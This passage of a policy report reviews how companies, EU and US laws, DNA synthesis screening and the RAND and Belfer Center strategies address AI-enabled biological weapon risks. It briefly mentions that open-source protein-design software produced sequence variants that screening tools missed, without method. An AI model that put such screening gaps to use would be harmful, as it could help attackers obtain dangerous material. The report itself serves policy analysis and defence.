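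The thresholds also measure different things. Meta's depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a dangerous model might not reach it if a competitor had already released a similar one. Microsoft's depends on how much the model helps people at several levels of training. Two companies could therefore test equally capable models and reach different conclusions while both following their own rules.

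Twenty companies had promised to publish such policies by then, starting with sixteen at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, neither of which was on METR's list of companies that had published one. Companies can also rewrite their policies at any time. Anthropic, for example, has since replaced version 2.2 of its policy, which METR used in its comparison, with version 3. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, calls company frameworks useful but "nonstandardized and vulnerable to competitive pressure".

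### What the law requires

Laws in Europe and the United States now make some of this compulsory:

| Law or policy | Who it covers | Main duties | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models sold or offered in the EU. The strictest duties are presumed to apply above 10^25 training operations | Test for and reduce serious risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Where to set thresholds, within limits; whether to follow the code of practice |
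| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | How strict the thresholds and safeguards are; whether to release a risky model |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of the most advanced models | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Much the same as in California |
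| US federal policy | No general law on AI developers | Export controls, and a new framework whose terms were still unpublished in mid-October | Nearly all safeguards against biological and chemical misuse |

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the EU's power to fine those developers followed a year later. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act describes the duties only briefly, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to comply. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

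The code requires every signatory with a sufficiently advanced model to assess the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, among others. Signatories must also define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that "has not been reached by the model". A company therefore has to decide in advance what would count as more dangerous than its current model, but it chooses that threshold itself.

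California's law instead requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that explains how it sets and checks its thresholds. A company that ignored its own framework would therefore be breaking the law, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the law doesn't specify which commitments the framework must include, which could tempt a cautious lawyer to promise less.

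SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. Outsiders otherwise know very little about such models, including Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2". The summaries are not sent to the public.

Most Claude models released in 2026 fell below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the state's rules may not apply to some of the most capable models now on sale. Anthropic includes those Claude models in its safety policy anyway. The EU's presumption starts at a tenth of California's level, and EU officials can also designate a model below the EU threshold if they consider it capable enough.

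These laws mostly do not cover biological AI tools. Training even the largest Evo 2 model took only a fifth of the EU's computing threshold and a fiftieth of California's. Evo 2 would probably not count as a general-purpose model in the EU anyway, because under the European Commission's guidelines such models normally generate language, images or video.

The Belfer Center says the United States has no comprehensive federal system that requires security standards for model weights, review before release, outside audits or incident reports, or that lets officials stop a release. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to require biosecurity tests before release and monitoring for misuse afterwards. They would also require developers to disclose more about the biological data they train on. CAISI or a similar body would set the testing standards. Companies that paid for independent audits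 and thorough attack testing could get tax credits, preference in government contracts and some protection from lawsuits.

Legal protection could be the most valuable of these rewards, and also the riskiest for the public. A company protected from lawsuits once it passed a fixed set of tests would have less reason to look for dangers the tests miss, so the tests would need frequent updates.

Berke and colleagues also say that no existing mechanism ties government action to particular advances in biological tools. They propose an "if-then" plan, under which officials agree now on what they will do if a tool reaches a given level of ability. Raj Panjabi, formerly the White House's top biosecurity official, also wants clear triggers for action before a crisis, and argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough (*I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, 2026). Such triggers would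 work for governments much as thresholds do for companies. But someone would have to test university tools regularly, which few developers do now.

### Screening DNA orders

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes safeguards that developers build into a model from "societal safeguards", which operate outside it. Of the latter, biosecurity specialists mention DNA synthesis screening most often. It has a major advantage over safeguards inside the model because it applies no matter which AI system a customer ordering DNA used, or whether they used one at all.

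*Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) describes a mandatory system in which companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA would check that each customer is a legitimate researcher, compare the order with a list of known dangerous sequences, and keep a record so that investigators could trace the order later. The same rules would apply to sellers of machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would require such machines to block dangerous sequences themselves.

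Screening is still largely voluntary for private businesses in the United States. According to the Belfer Center, existing frameworks improve screening for federally funded research but don't bind every private provider. One careless company can weaken the whole system, because a customer can take a refused order elsewhere. The chief executives of all the leading AI companies endorsed an approach to screening in June 2026, and members of Congress have proposed legislation. Screening may appeal to AI companies partly because they don't have to pay for it or slow their own releases.

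Lists of known dangers also become outdated. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) mentions an experiment in which researchers used open-source protein-design software to produce variants that screening tools did not reliably catch. The researchers later helped patch the gap. CSIS warns that efforts to add more sequences could quickly fall behind, because the necessary data arrive slowly and unevenly. Guerra also wants screening by function, as do Sherwood-Randall and colleagues.

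In August 2026, the journal *Science* published an experiment in which AI models designed new viruses that infect bacteria. Guerra treats it as a warning but says that AI models can't yet design viruses that infect humans. The experiment also required elite scientists with excellent equipment, who tested hundreds of designs. Screening companies therefore probably have some time to improve their methods, but they have less reason to delay the simpler checks on known sequences and customers, which would already help against a beginner.

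Guerra calls synthesis screening necessary but not sufficient. Some attackers can obtain biological material without ordering DNA, and others know enough to manage without AI. Screening also does not cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, which depend on other materials with their own controls.

### Two strategies from August 2026

RAND and Harvard's Belfer Center each published a broad plan for biological threats in August 2026. RAND's plan has nine measures, grouped by whether they limit access to hazardous information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse, or deter people from trying. The Belfer Center's plan, the report by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, ranges from AI rules to the supply of medicines.

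RAND's plan is deliberately narrow. According to ScholarPeer, it considers only events about ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and concentrates on preventing a release. Measured by reported deaths, that would mean at least 70 million people killed. RAND sorted possible attackers into six profiles, from individuals or small groups with few resources to a state whose science is nearly as advanced as America's. A lack of information or materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly can't stop a state programme, so RAND would try to convince the state's leaders that an attack would fail or be traced to them.

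For that reason RAND counts public health as a form of deterrence. If health agencies can spot an engineered outbreak quickly, identify its source and contain it, an attacker has less to gain. Guerra adds that this deters attackers only if governments show they can do it, for instance by responding quickly to natural outbreaks. The argument is persuasive when the attacker is a state seeking military or political advantage, but it seems much weaker for a group that wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't mind being caught. RAND also considers ideologically driven groups hard to deter.

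Sherwood-Randall and colleagues rely even more on recovery. They recommend working towards global limits on AI-enabled biotechnology but are "skeptical about their effectiveness", and they call it unrealistic to rely on prevention alone. They propose deterrence by resilience, which means detecting and recovering from outbreaks so quickly that an attack is no longer worth the trouble. Six of their 22 principal recommendations are about prevention. Three of these cover AI models and laboratory systems, and the other three cover biological data, DNA synthesis and laboratory research, with one each. The remaining 16 recommendations cover disease monitoring, tracing the source of an outbreak, emergency reserves, clinical trials, manufacturing and international cooperation.

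Neither plan ranks AI safeguards above or below synthesis screening. RAND describes its measures as mutually reinforcing, and the Belfer Center plan by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues arranges its measures by stage, from preventing an attack to recovering from one. RAND and the Belfer Center differ on how much to expect from prevention as a whole, partly because their plans differ in scope. RAND left out natural outbreaks, which disease monitoring and vaccine factories also help against. A government could therefore justify paying for the Belfer Center's health measures even if it doubted that anyone would ever use AI to make a weapon.

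The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), a third plan, calls for investment in both AI safeguards and screening. It argues that company safeguards can't be enough because companies can't control open models. Earlier, Dettman and colleagues, also at RAND, listed possible measures according to the steps an attacker would have to take. Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*, collected further ideas from a two-day workshop of 22 specialists, who also considered how each measure might fail.

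All these priorities rest largely on expert judgement. Laboratory trials have measured how much AI helps beginners, but nobody has run a comparable test of how many attackers each protection would stop. There is therefore little evidence to settle disagreements among experts about where to spend additional money.

### Do rules only burden the careful?

A common objection to AI safety laws is that careful developers will bear the burden of complying while careless ones ignore the laws. A law in California doesn't stop anyone from downloading a Chinese model. If compliance makes American models slower or more restrictive, honest customers may leave too, which would give careful companies less influence over how people use AI.

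Compliance can be cheap, as Anthropic's newer classifiers show. The larger burden falls on scientists whose legitimate questions get blocked, though careful design can reduce that too. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues accept that regulation has drawbacks and want the government to keep checking how the rules affect innovation.

Rules can also help careful companies. A company that delays a release to finish its safeguards may lose customers to one that doesn't. If the law requires the same safeguards from both, the careful company is at less of a disadvantage. This works only among companies the law can reach, but those include the developers of the most capable public models.

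Most people who might misuse a model didn't build it. An attacker who ignores the law still has to get past the safeguards of a company that obeys it, or use a weaker model. Rules that only the leading companies followed could therefore keep a new ability away from most attackers for the several months that open-weight models take to catch up.

That delay is valuable only if someone uses it. Biological defences are slow to build, and ScholarPeer reports that the hardest of RAND's nine measures would take more than four years. Governments would have to start paying for those defences well before a dangerous model exists, which is another reason to agree on triggers early.

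The objection is strongest internationally. RAND found that several of its measures would be weaker if the United States acted alone, and Guerra writes that no set of access controls will work "if it only covers half the globe". Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore propose regular talks with China on reducing the risk, similar to past cooperation against nuclear terrorism. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Biological misuse would be a natural subject for the dialogue, since neither country would be safe from a pandemic that began in the other.
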